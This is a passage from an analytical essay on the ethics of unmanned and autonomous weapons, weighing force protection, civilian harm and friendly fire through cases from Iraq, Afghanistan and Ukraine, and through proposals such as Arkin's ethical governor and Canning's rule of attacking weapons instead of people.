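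Buying equipment quickly involves a similar choice. A bomb-disposal robot that arrives a year early may save lives during that year. Turse reports that Hegseth also suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible, which would give engineers realistic results sooner. But an untested weapon that fails there could harm American soldiers or civilians, who would not be at risk on an empty test range.

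Mass has no fixed effect on casualties, since a hundred cheap drones could replace a dangerous patrol or let a commander attack a hundred more positions. Endurance can make an attack more careful, because operators whose aircraft circles over a house all day may see that a family lives there. It also lets a force keep striking after its crews would have gone home, and Hegseth spoke of "unrelenting pressure" on the enemy. The ability to work under jamming lets a supply robot deliver blood to a wounded soldier, but it also lets an armed drone attack when nobody can call it off.

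### Whom the texts leave out

Civilians are the largest group missing from the American texts on unmanned programmes. Other American rules, including Directive 3000.09 and the law of war, protect them, but these rules limit a programme rather than give it an aim. If reducing civilian casualties were an aim, an engineer would have a reason to keep improving a weapon after it passed its tests, and an official could ask for money for that work.

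None of the texts in the table gives sparing enemy fighters for its own sake as a goal, and enemy deaths count as progress towards Fedorov's target. Robots could make it easier to take prisoners, since a robot can wait for someone to surrender without exposing a soldier to a possible trick. Ukraine already publicises cases of Russians surrendering to its robots, but no government in the table has made such surrenders a main goal of its unmanned programmes.

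These goals also omit some people on the force's own side. The first-contact aim and the Army's protection objective cover American soldiers but not contractors or allied troops. Drone operators near the front are soldiers, but they are not the crew who would otherwise be inside an unmanned vehicle.

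## The argument from protecting one's own forces

The case for sending a machine in a soldier's place has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A commander should not expose soldiers to lethal risks that the mission does not require.
2. An unmanned system can carry out the mission as well as soldiers can.
3. The commander should therefore send the unmanned system.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but the second is true only of some tasks. A remotely controlled arm can place a charge beside a roadside bomb about as well as a technician can, but it is of little use for calming a frightened crowd at a checkpoint. The argument is also only about harm to one's own soldiers, so it needs a further condition about what the machine does to other people.

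### Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, supplied such a condition in *Moral Predators*, a 2010 article about remotely piloted aircraft. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes the article's central rule, which Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk. If X orders Y to accomplish a good goal, then, other things being equal, X must choose a means that is just, does not leave the world worse off, and does not expose Y to potentially lethal risk. X may expose Y to such a risk only if it helps to accomplish the goal in a way that safer means cannot.

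Strawser concludes that leaders have a duty to use unmanned aircraft when doing so protects people engaged in a justified act without preventing them from acting justly. The burden of proof then falls on anyone who wants to use a crewed aircraft, much as it did under Congress's 2006 rule on new crewed systems.

Strawser's principle creates a duty only if the cause is just. Russian supply robots keep drivers alive, as Ukrainian ones do, but if the invasion is unjust, Russian commanders have no duty under the principle to use them. The particular act must also be just, and a strike on soldiers who have surrendered is a crime however safe the pilot is. In *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, McMahan (2012) raises the worry that such weapons appeal to leaders whose citizens would not accept losses. The principle does not cover this worry, because it compares ways of reaching a goal that somebody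 has already chosen.

The exception is too broad if read literally. Olsthoorn describes the Kaiten, a Japanese torpedo of the Second World War whose pilot had no chance of survival and whose crew compartment made it only minimally more accurate. Japan's cause aside, the exception would allow such a weapon, because the pilot's death added something that a safer torpedo could not. A workable version of the principle has to take into account how large the gain is relative to the risk.

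Strawser extends this argument only to remotely controlled drones. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, he says the prospect of autonomous drones scares him and insists on "a human agent involved who's morally responsible". Concern for soldiers' safety alone would favour an autonomous drone wherever it kept one more operator out of danger, so his objection to autonomy has to rest on the requirement of justice.

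Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, disputes the point about responsibility. He argues that today's software performs narrow tasks and makes no wilful choices, so investigators can hold operators and commanders to account for it as they would for a cruise missile. If Lewis is right, Strawser's objection to autonomy is much weaker. Strawser's principle would still give no reason to favour autonomy unless someone showed that autonomy protects soldiers whom remote control leaves in danger.

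### Bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

Bomb disposal comes closest to satisfying both premises. A technician in a padded suit often has to walk up to a suspected bomb unless a robot is available to do the work by camera and mechanical arm while the technician stays behind cover. According to the Pentagon's 2011 roadmap, about 8,000 unmanned ground vehicles had been used in Iraq and Afghanistan. By September 2010 they had carried out more than 125,000 missions, and bomb-disposal teams had used them to detect and defeat over 11,000 improvised bombs. Operators drove the robots by remote control. The change did not put civilians at greater risk and may have made them safer, since a technician who is not standing over a bomb has more time to clear the street.

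The number of lives saved is harder to establish, because technicians survived most walks to a bomb and sometimes still had to make the walk when a robot got stuck. If one walk in 200 would have killed a technician, the robots saved 55 lives on those 11,000 bombs, but if the rate was one in 1,000, they saved 11.

Although the coalition force in Afghanistan had thousands of robots by 2010, improvised bombs killed more than 350 of its troops that year, more than in any earlier year of the war, according to the independent tally iCasualties. More troops were on patrol and insurgents were laying more bombs. A disposal robot helps only after someone has found the bomb, and many of the dead were on patrols that set off bombs they had not detected. The robots may well have prevented a higher toll, but this cannot be confirmed from the total alone.

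### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine provides much more evidence, nearly all of it from one side. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives monthly figures from the Delta system. Supply and evacuation missions rose every month and reached 25,143 in August 2026, more than three times the January level. The defence ministry's latest total for the year, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, is over 203,000, which implies roughly 30,000 a month since August.

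Bidochko explains that the last few kilometres matter so much because large trucks stop well short of the front. Soldiers then move the load to pickups, to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to their own backs. Some have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave a position. Robots now do much of this work. One regiment uses them for up to 90 per cent of its deliveries, and the 3rd Assault Brigade reports that they carry out all its battlefield evacuations of the wounded and dead.

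Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, Ukrainian commanders sent a robot called a Bizon to evacuate a wounded soldier because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. The robot covered about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours. A drone hit it and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

There is much less evidence from assaults. Combat makes up only 2 per cent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot tasks. In July 2025 the brigade announced that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots, and it later reported that an armed robot had held a position for 45 days. In July 2026 another brigade used an unmanned boat to land a robot with a machine gun on the Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast. Two years earlier, commandos from five Ukrainian special-forces units had raided the same spit in person, destroyed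 equipment and withdrawn. The two operations are hard to compare, because one robot with a machine gun can't do everything that those units can.

*Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that the loss of ground robots is forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs. If that is accurate, many of the robots had been replacing people. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of Russian ground robots since 2022 is only 3,213. Both figures also come from Russia's opponent.

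### Lives saved in a task and losses in the war

Unmanned systems cause much of the danger that ground robots protect soldiers from. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the *New York Times* that drones caused about 70 per cent of casualties on both sides. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry recorded its highest monthly figure for such casualties, almost 34,000, in March 2026. These are a belligerent's claims about its enemy, and no neutral body has a comparable count.

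Thomas (2026) reports a higher figure in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in September 2026 that drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. The share of casualties could be quite different, because a drone may hit an empty truck while a single shell may wound ten people.

Drones also make wounds more dangerous by preventing rescue. Commanders quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded* say that up to 70 per cent of Russian casualties are deaths. In most modern wars the wounded have outnumbered the dead by about three to one or more. Russian military bloggers cited in CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* estimate that soldiers survive 20 to 35 minutes on average on certain parts of the front.

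A robot that replaces a driver on a road threatened by drones may well save his life, though without drones the road might have been safe enough to drive. Ukrainian commanders still have reason to use robots, since they cannot make Russia give up its drones. But counting successful missions cannot show that unmanned systems have reduced the losses of the war. Ukraine's systems have saved its soldiers by carrying supplies and by stopping attacks before they reached the trenches, while Russia's have killed Ukrainian soldiers in large numbers.

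Public figures for Ukraine's own losses are not enough to determine whether unmanned systems have, on balance, reduced them. Zelenskyy put military deaths at about 46,000 in February 2025 and 55,000 a year later, but outside estimates are much higher. Both of his figures predate most of the growth in robot missions.

### Three reasons for adding autonomy

Supporters of autonomous weapons often use the same argument made for removing the crew, which is that it protects one's own forces. In *‘Killer robots’ are coming. Is the US ready for the consequences?*, Wetzel (2022), then a US Air Force fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists lower risk to forces among their attractions, along with speed and simpler logistics. But a remotely piloted aircraft already keeps its crew off the battlefield, so supporters need a further reason to make it autonomous.

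Jamming is the most convincing candidate, and an example with invented figures helps show how much it could matter. Suppose a position needs 1,000 urgent deliveries. If soldiers carry them, four people spend three hours in the open on each run, and each has a 1 per cent chance per hour of becoming a casualty. With a remotely controlled robot, two operators spend three hours in a dugout at a tenth of that risk, but one run in five fails because of jamming, and soldiers then have to make the delivery themselves. A robot that can drive itself when the link drops fails only once in 20 runs, and its operators need half an hour to load and launch it.

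| Method | Casualties among operators | Casualties among soldiers making deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers carry the load | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Remote control | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Self-driving robot | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Removing the crew prevents 90 casualties and autonomy prevents another 23, most of them among soldiers who would have had to finish failed runs. This serious benefit depends on how bad the jamming is and whether anything else would overcome it. If a better link cut remote failures to one in 20, remote control would lead to 12 casualties and autonomy would prevent only five more. Both armies in Ukraine have such a link, a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Jammers cannot affect it, but it limits range and can snag.

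The robot in this example makes no decision about force. It only needs to drive itself to bring the water forward or the wounded back. Jamming also interrupts attacks, so drones commonly use software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone through the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the success rate of drone strikes from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. Crews who need fewer flights spend less time exposed. A person still selects the target, so the drone is semi-autonomous under the American directive. Jamming is a reason for autonomous target selection only where an operator cannot choose the target before the link fails.

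Danger to operators is the next candidate. Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces make up 2.5 per cent of the country's military personnel and claim credit for 35 per cent of hits on enemy targets, which gives an enemy good reason to target their crews. Russia's Rubikon centre, a drone organisation set up in 2024, has made Ukrainian pilots and their supply routes a priority. Ukraine's bonus scheme for its own drone units awards more points for a Russian drone operator than for an infantryman. Neither army publishes its losses among drone crews, so the size of the danger is unknown.

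Autonomy could protect drone crews because pilots who steer by radio must stay in place and transmit signals that the enemy can trace. A crew that launches a weapon needing no further guidance can leave immediately. Somebody must still carry the drone forward, arm it and launch it, which is also dangerous. Pilots can also reduce their risk without autonomy. Ukrainian units steer some ground robots over satellite internet from well behind the front, and other units place the antenna away from the dugout. The argument is therefore strongest for short-range weapons whose crews have neither option.

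The last candidate is that one person must control many machines. Even one drone can need several people, and an army short of soldiers cannot add many drones if each needs its own team. Suppose 24 people in six teams fly six drones, and new software lets a team of four supervise all six. The commander could send the other 20 to the rear, which would protect them, or keep all 24 at the front and fly 36 drones. The second choice may win the battle, and may save infantry by doing so, but it leaves just as many operators in danger.

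Supervisors also have less time for each machine as the number of machines grows. If six drones need permission to fire within the same minute, the supervisor has ten seconds for each decision. Wetzel, who favours preparing to use such weapons, warns that they are likely to kill some friendly troops by mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Automated weapons have already killed friendly forces. The Patriot air-defence system tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them using software and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft within 11 days.

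The first was a British Tornado, returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft, based on its flight path, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. British investigators concluded that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so its crew could not easily check the track with other units. The crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. Soon afterwards, an American F-16's warning system detected a Patriot radar tracking the aircraft. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

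The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, whose fighter the software had mistaken for a ballistic missile. A person approved the first shot and the system launched the second automatically, but in both cases the crew acted on a false classification that they had little time or information to challenge. The British inquiry found that training had taught the Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

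A 2005 Defense Science Board report on the Patriot pointed to another cause. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in this war the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Two fatal errors in 41,000 flights is a tiny rate, but two of the 11 targets the system shot at, or 18 per cent, were friendly. Even a very accurate classifier will direct a large share of its attacks at the wrong targets if real enemies are rare enough.

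Automation may still have saved more of the coalition's people than it killed. In the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile got past a Patriot battery and killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. Stopping one such missile would save more lives than the three lost in 2003, and no crew could intercept a ballistic missile by hand. The cases are evidence that a machine which removes one danger to soldiers can add another, and that a nominal supervisor may not catch its mistakes, but they are not an argument against automatic defence itself.

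Friendly fire matters more as the enemy becomes less able to hit back. Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, reports that accidents and friendly fire caused most American deaths in most U.S. wars between 1991 and the fall of Baghdad in 2003.

### Riskless warfare

A few critics object to the aim of complete safety itself. The best-known version of this objection is *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) by Paul Kahn, a legal scholar at Yale. Soldiers on opposite sides are usually not personally guilty of anything that deserves death. In Kahn's account, they may kill each other because each threatens the other, so both act in self-defence. If one side can kill without any danger to itself, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves and that permission lapses. Their work starts to resemble policing, and police, unlike soldiers, may not kill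 someone merely for belonging to a group. The paradox is that leaders have a duty to protect their soldiers, but fulfilling it completely would undermine the soldiers' right to fight.

Kaempf defends a similar view but concedes that perfectly equal risk has probably never existed, since every army tries to hurt its enemy without getting hurt. He looks instead for reciprocity across a whole war, and thinks American technology had begun to move warfare beyond it. His concession makes the argument hard to apply, because nobody has established how much danger a soldier must face to keep the right to fire. Even with its technology, the United States had lost 1,961 military personnel in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq by August 2012, according to Kaempf.

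Defenders of remote warfare reply that soldiers have always been allowed to kill enemies who pose no immediate threat to them. Olsthoorn recalls the poet Robert Graves, who declined to shoot a bathing German soldier in the First World War. The political scientist Yvonne Chiu regards such reluctance as a mistake about what war is, since nobody promised either side an equal chance. Legally, the bather is a legitimate target. A simpler reply is that people may use force to defend others. A drone pilot in a bunker who stops an assault is protecting the infantry in the trench, whom the attackers threaten whether or not the pilot is safe.

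This reply works for Ukraine, where drone crews and infantry are both at risk of being killed. It is weaker for strikes in places such as Yemen or Pakistan, where the attacker may have no troops nearby and the target may not be about to attack anyone. Kahn is right that such killings need a justification based on what the person targeted has done or is about to do. His objection applies about equally to remote control and autonomy, because a pilot on another continent is already safe.

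### Risk transfer

In *The New Western Way of War* (2005), the sociologist Martin Shaw objects more concretely that Western armies kept their own casualties low by methods that put local civilians in greater danger, which he calls risk transfer. The usual example is NATO's high-altitude bombing in the Kosovo war. Olsthoorn reports that only about 35 per cent of the bombs and missiles were "smart", and cites the military ethicist Martin Cook, who thought flying lower would have been more precise but riskier. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), Luban puts the civilian deaths at more than a thousand, over twice Human Rights Watch's estimate.

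Unmanned aircraft can fly low and slowly over a target without endangering a pilot. When they do, protecting the attacker no longer seems to conflict with protecting civilians. Olsthoorn therefore criticises anyone who would reject drones because their crews take no risk. If a crewed aircraft would put civilians in more danger, sending one would only prove the pilot's courage.

Risk can still move to civilians when the machine detects less than the soldier it replaces. Soldiers at a door can hear a child crying inside, while a robot may have only one camera, a poor microphone and a video feed that freezes. A force that sends the robot anyway makes its own soldiers safer and the people inside less safe. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and conclude that some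 will meet this requirement. Lewis draws on their work to propose a practical test, which is that the machine should pose no more risk to civilians than a human soldier would. Under this test, force protection counts as a benefit only after the machine has passed.

### How much risk soldiers owe civilians

Lewis's test assumes that a force may not trade civilian lives for its soldiers' safety. The Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin had challenged that assumption in 2005. According to Luban, they hold that a state fighting terrorists should give first priority to sparing its own citizens and others under its effective control, then its soldiers, and then civilians in territory it does not control. McMahan calls the general idea of putting soldiers' safety first the "priority of combatants". Kasher and Yadlin argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and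 in Israel often a conscript, and that the state must be able to justify each danger to which it exposes him.

The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered this argument in 2009, after Israel's war in Gaza that winter. They asked readers to imagine that Hezbollah fighters had seized an Israeli kibbutz. The hostages are Israelis in the first version, American Jews who support Israel in the second, and American critics of Israel in the third. In the fourth, the residents have escaped and Hezbollah has brought in Lebanese villagers as human shields. Margalit and Walzer think that the rescuers should accept the same risks in all four cases, since the hostages' nationality and opinions do not affect their innocence. Rocker (2009), in *Bombing civilians*, quotes their general rule, which is to fight near foreign civilians with "the same care as if your citizens were noncombatants".

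Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that the kibbutz example was a straw man, because the kibbutz lay in territory under Israel's effective control. They also denied ignoring foreign civilians. They wrote that Israel had dropped leaflets in Gaza, fired non-lethal warning shots and made over 150,000 telephone calls telling people to leave. In their view, a force must accept burdens to protect civilians, but these need not include danger to its soldiers.

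Margalit and Walzer answered that an army that has to fight its way into a place does not control it. They also argued that warnings were not enough. American forces in Vietnam had warned civilians to leave free-fire zones, but some always stayed because they were old, ill, frightened or caring for somebody. Finding out who has stayed usually means sending soldiers to look.

In a later exchange, Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, put most of the blame for civilian deaths on terrorists who hide among their neighbours. They asked why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a neighbour who chooses not to leave. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, accepted that the terrorists bear primary responsibility but denied that they bear all of it. He also argued that Kasher and Yadlin are inconsistent, because they accept proportionality,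 which will sometimes rule out the attack safest for soldiers on the grounds that it would kill too many civilians. Soldiers must then use a more dangerous method, so even Kasher and Yadlin's view requires them to accept some risk for the sake of civilians.

Walzer has the stronger argument, although "some risk" is vague, as he admits. Kasher and Yadlin are right that conscripts deserve a reason for the dangers they face. Sparing people who have done nothing wrong is such a reason, and Walzer says a democratic government can give it. The law also does not distinguish between civilians by nationality, as Luban points out.

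Unmanned systems could make the dispute less important. Luban frames it as a choice between close engagement, in which soldiers go from house to house and hold their fire around civilians, and distant engagement, in which they destroy the house from afar. In 2011 he set aside the possibility that drones could distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, treating it as science fiction. Small drones and ground robots can now enter a building ahead of the troops and send back pictures while their operators stay outside.

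Walzer's example of a soldier doing his duty is Frank Richards, whose job in the First World War was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards first shouted a warning in case there were civilians inside, knowing that an armed German might come up shooting. A robot with a loudspeaker could give the same warning and wait much longer for an answer. Because no soldier would be at risk while it waited, Kasher and Yadlin's ranking would not justify hurrying, and they and Walzer could agree on what to do. They would still disagree if the robot could not distinguish civilians from soldiers and the only way to find out who was inside was to send a soldier into the cellar.

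## The argument that autonomous weapons spare civilians

The best argument for autonomous weapons starts from human error. Soldiers often have seconds to decide whether a stranger is dangerous, and they may be tired, frightened or angry. CNA traced about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to mistaken identity. In one case it describes, from February 2010, American snipers shot dead a man who had climbed out of a ditch a few minutes after a firefight, holding something that looked like a weapon. The Afghan police beside them realised that he was a local farmer.

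A machine in the snipers' place would not have been afraid and could have waited for a better look. Even an imperfect machine would save lives if it did better than the snipers. CNA also argues that the law might oblige states to use autonomous weapons if they proved safer for civilians than soldiers are, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons.

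Supporters also object to banning a technology for its present faults. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) suggests that the sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians. Self-driving cars have improved, which is consistent with that argument. CNA cites an early study in which they crashed five times as often as ordinary cars, although the self-driving cars were never at fault. By 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo was reporting about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But fighters, unlike pedestrians, may try to deceive the sensors by dressing and behaving like civilians.

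### Five mechanisms in the 2018 American paper

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN weapons talks, gives the most detailed official version of the case. It lists five ways technologies related to autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to civilians. The last two columns of the table are an assessment of the paper's examples, not part of the paper.

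| Mechanism | Example in the paper | What protects civilians | Does it need autonomous target selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction or deactivation | Anti-aircraft shells that destroy themselves if they miss | A device in the munition | No |
| Awareness of civilians | Software that searches drone video | Image recognition for analysts | No |
| Prediction of an attack's effects | Software that estimates collateral damage | A decision aid for planners | No |
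| Automated targeting | Guided bombs; submunitions that detect tanks | Guidance and, in some weapons, target recognition | Only if the weapon finds its own targets |
| Less need for immediate fire in self-defence | Scout robots; gunshot detectors; guns that shoot down rockets | Distance, sensors and interception | Only for interception |

An anti-aircraft shell that misses its target falls back to the ground, so a shell that destroys itself in the air is safer for the people below. The self-destruct device works equally well whether a person or a program aimed the gun.

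Awareness and prediction both help people before an attack. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for analysing images with AI, began in 2017 as a way to search more drone video than analysts could watch. Planning software can estimate collateral damage in minutes, which once took hours or days, and help planners choose a safer weapon, aim point or angle of attack. Better predictions might also cover indirect harm. CNA describes an air strike on a bridge in Raqqa, Syria, that reportedly killed no civilians but cut the city's main water pipe, leaving an estimated 200,000 people without safe water.

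The paper's American examples of precision mostly involve weapons that guide themselves to a target a person has chosen. American aircraft attacked the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam for seven years, with hundreds of sorties and bombs, before a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The GBU-53/B, a newer bomb, weighs about 200 pounds and can search for, classify and prioritise targets. The CBU-105 comes closer to the disputed kind of autonomy because it releases submunitions that search for armoured vehicles on their own.

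More precise weapons do less damage per attack, but they may lead to more attacks. Suppose a commander rejects strikes on ten houses because a large bomb would probably kill six civilians at each. If a smaller bomb would kill only one at each, the commander might approve all ten strikes. Ten civilians would then die who would otherwise have lived.

The most persuasive part of the argument concerns self-defence. Troops under fire have little time to check for civilians. A scout robot can meet an ambush first, and a detector called Boomerang can locate the source of gunfire in less than a second, so troops need not guess which window it came from. A gun that shoots down mortar rounds gives them time to plan a response. This gun must fire autonomously, but only at mortar rounds. The robot and the detector can help even when soldiers make every decision to fire.

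In 2020 the American delegation distinguished several uses of autonomy in weapons. One, described in the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), was to select and engage targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. Critics most want to restrict this use, and few of the 2018 examples involve it. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) repeated the five mechanisms and proposed that the talks catalogue more examples, without separating those that depend on this use of autonomy from those that do not.

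### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a more direct argument for letting machines decide. In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a 2007 technical report funded by the US Army, he predicted that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, even if it is destroyed as a result. It feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

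He also hoped that machines would avoid the human tendency to interpret new information to fit existing expectations. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* believed that an aircraft was descending to attack them, although the ship's system showed it climbing. The crew shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor is software between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It works in roughly five steps:

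1. The robot's control software proposes an attack on a target.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission information into statements it can reason about, for example that the target is a tank or that it stands in a cemetery.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an order that requires the attack. If there is none, the robot holds fire even when the attack would be lawful.
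5. It estimates the civilian harm from different weapons and aim points, and chooses a combination that should work with the least harm. If every combination would cause excessive harm, it blocks the attack.

In simplified form, the robot may carry out attack *a* only if

F(a) = 0, O(a) ≥ 1 and H(a) ≤ M(a)

F is the number of prohibitions the attack would violate, and O is the number of orders requiring it. H is the expected civilian harm, and M is the most harm that the target's military importance could justify. By default, the robot does not fire. An operator can overrule the governor but must explicitly accept responsibility.

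Arkin added a component that compares the harm an attack does with the harm the robot predicted. If the actual harm is greater, a variable he called guilt rises, and the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. When the variable reaches its maximum, the robot can no longer fire at all. The variable does not represent a feeling, but it would stop a machine from repeating the same error indefinitely, which is a danger when hundreds of machines run the same software.

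Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. In one, based on a real event in Afghanistan, an unmanned aircraft found a large group of fighters at a funeral, and the governor blocked an attack because they were in a cemetery. The test showed that software can apply a rule once it has the right facts, but not that a robot can get those facts from a blurred image. If the robot classifies a girl cutting grass as an armed man, F is zero when it should be one, and the governor will allow the attack. Arkin acknowledged that recognition was a hard problem and later supported a moratorium on these weapons until they could meet his standard.

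Much of the proposal would also work without autonomous target selection. A remote operator is already out of danger and can sacrifice the machine. A governor fitted to a remotely controlled gun could block an unlawful shot by a tired or angry operator. The 2018 American paper mentions a simple version of this, a remotely operated gun mount with programmable no-fire zones. Such a gun would fire only if the operator chose to shoot and the program allowed it, whereas Arkin's robot could fire on the program's decision alone.

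An operator who is out of danger can still feel pressure to fire. In February 2010 the crew of a Predator drone watched a small convoy in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for about three and a half hours. The crew was far away and safe, but it was worried about an American team on the ground that expected an attack. According to CNA, the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. Imagery analysts told the crew that children were present. The crew did not pass this on, and helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. A robot programmed to disregard its own survival would still need some way of weighing a possible threat to other people.

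### Canning's proposal to attack weapons instead of people

John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center, suggested a way to avoid the hardest recognition problem. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 conference presentation, he proposed that autonomous systems identify and destroy the enemy's weapons rather than the people using them. A human operator would take control when the target was a person.

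Canning had practical aims too. If every armed robot needed its own operator, unmanned forces would save little manpower. He also thought lawyers would accept autonomous attacks on weapons more readily than attacks on people, because an enemy weapon is plainly a military objective. In his 2009 article *You've Just Been Disarmed. Have a Nice Day!*, he developed the idea that a force might defeat its enemies without killing them. This is one of the few proposals in the field that would spare enemy fighters as well as civilians, and it would give enemy losses a positive weight in the weighted sum of casualties.

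The proposal works best when the weapon is away from its users, like an unattended rocket launcher or an unmanned aircraft. A tank usually has a crew inside, so destroying it may kill three or four people. A rifle is even harder to target without casualties, since few munitions could wreck it without injuring the person holding it. Carrying a rifle is also poor evidence that someone is a fighter in countries where farmers and shopkeepers carry them. Canning accepted that people near a targeted weapon might die, so his rule does not guarantee their safety unless a force also requires the weapon to be unattended.

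With that extra condition, the rule is attractive. It would prohibit attacks on groups of people walking along a road, which have included some of the worst mistakes. Fighters could also save themselves simply by leaving their weapons and walking away. A remote operator could follow the same rule, so it does not require autonomy, but it makes autonomous target selection less dangerous where a force has another reason to want it.

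### How civilians come to harm

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents to argue that a force has to know why civilians are dying before it can choose a remedy. Between 2006 and 2008, commanders in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian casualties on the assumption that nearly all of them were collateral damage rather than cases of mistaken identity, and the number of incidents kept rising.

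Better procedures reduced civilian harm in both Iraq and Afghanistan. In the first half of 2005, American forces in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties by firing at people and vehicles that seemed threatening, mainly at checkpoints and near convoys. They often fired at distances far greater than self-defence required. Casualties fell significantly after commanders changed the procedures. In Afghanistan, analysts found in 2009 and 2010 that pilots had become more careful about bombing houses but still attacked gatherings of people in the open. Some strikes that had begun in self-defence continued after the danger was over. New guidance addressed both problems, and civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year of the wider reforms. Any autonomous weapon therefore has to do better than a well-trained force with good procedures, which is harder than improving on the forces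 of 2008.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four uses of AI as promising places to start:

- Software could watch the area around a target and send an alert when somebody enters it.
- It could compare new images with those behind the collateral damage estimate and point out changes, such as extra cars beside a building.
- It could notice that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew had been following.
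- It could recognise a red cross or red crescent that people had missed. Australia's armed forces have tried this in field experiments.

Each of the four gives people a reason to stop or look again, and none selects a target. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who thinks that AI could help armed forces improve their record but that people should remain accountable.

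On 29 August 2021, American forces killed ten civilians in a drone strike in Kabul after mistaking an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) notes that they also failed to see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video. Software watching a wider area might have found the children. Correcting the mistake about the aid worker would have been much harder for software, because that mistake depended on how people had interpreted his ordinary movements around the city.

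### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

CNA's comparison of armed drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan is based on Larry Lewis's study for the US military, which covered mid-2010 to mid-2011. The full study is classified, but Geographical Imaginations (2013), a geography blog, quotes its public summary. Drone strikes caused about as many civilian casualties "per incident" as crewed aircraft did, but were ten times as likely to cause them "per engagement".

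The blog's author complained that the summary did not explain the difference between an engagement and an incident. Lewis's later work suggests that an engagement is any attack, and an incident is an attack that harms civilians. If aircraft made 2,000 attacks, to use an invented figure, drones would have made about 100 of them, since they accounted for 5 to 6 per cent of weapon releases at the time.

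| | Attacks | Share that harm civilians | Incidents | Casualties at three per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 100 | 10% | 10 | 30 |
| Crewed aircraft | 1,900 | 1% | 19 | 57 |

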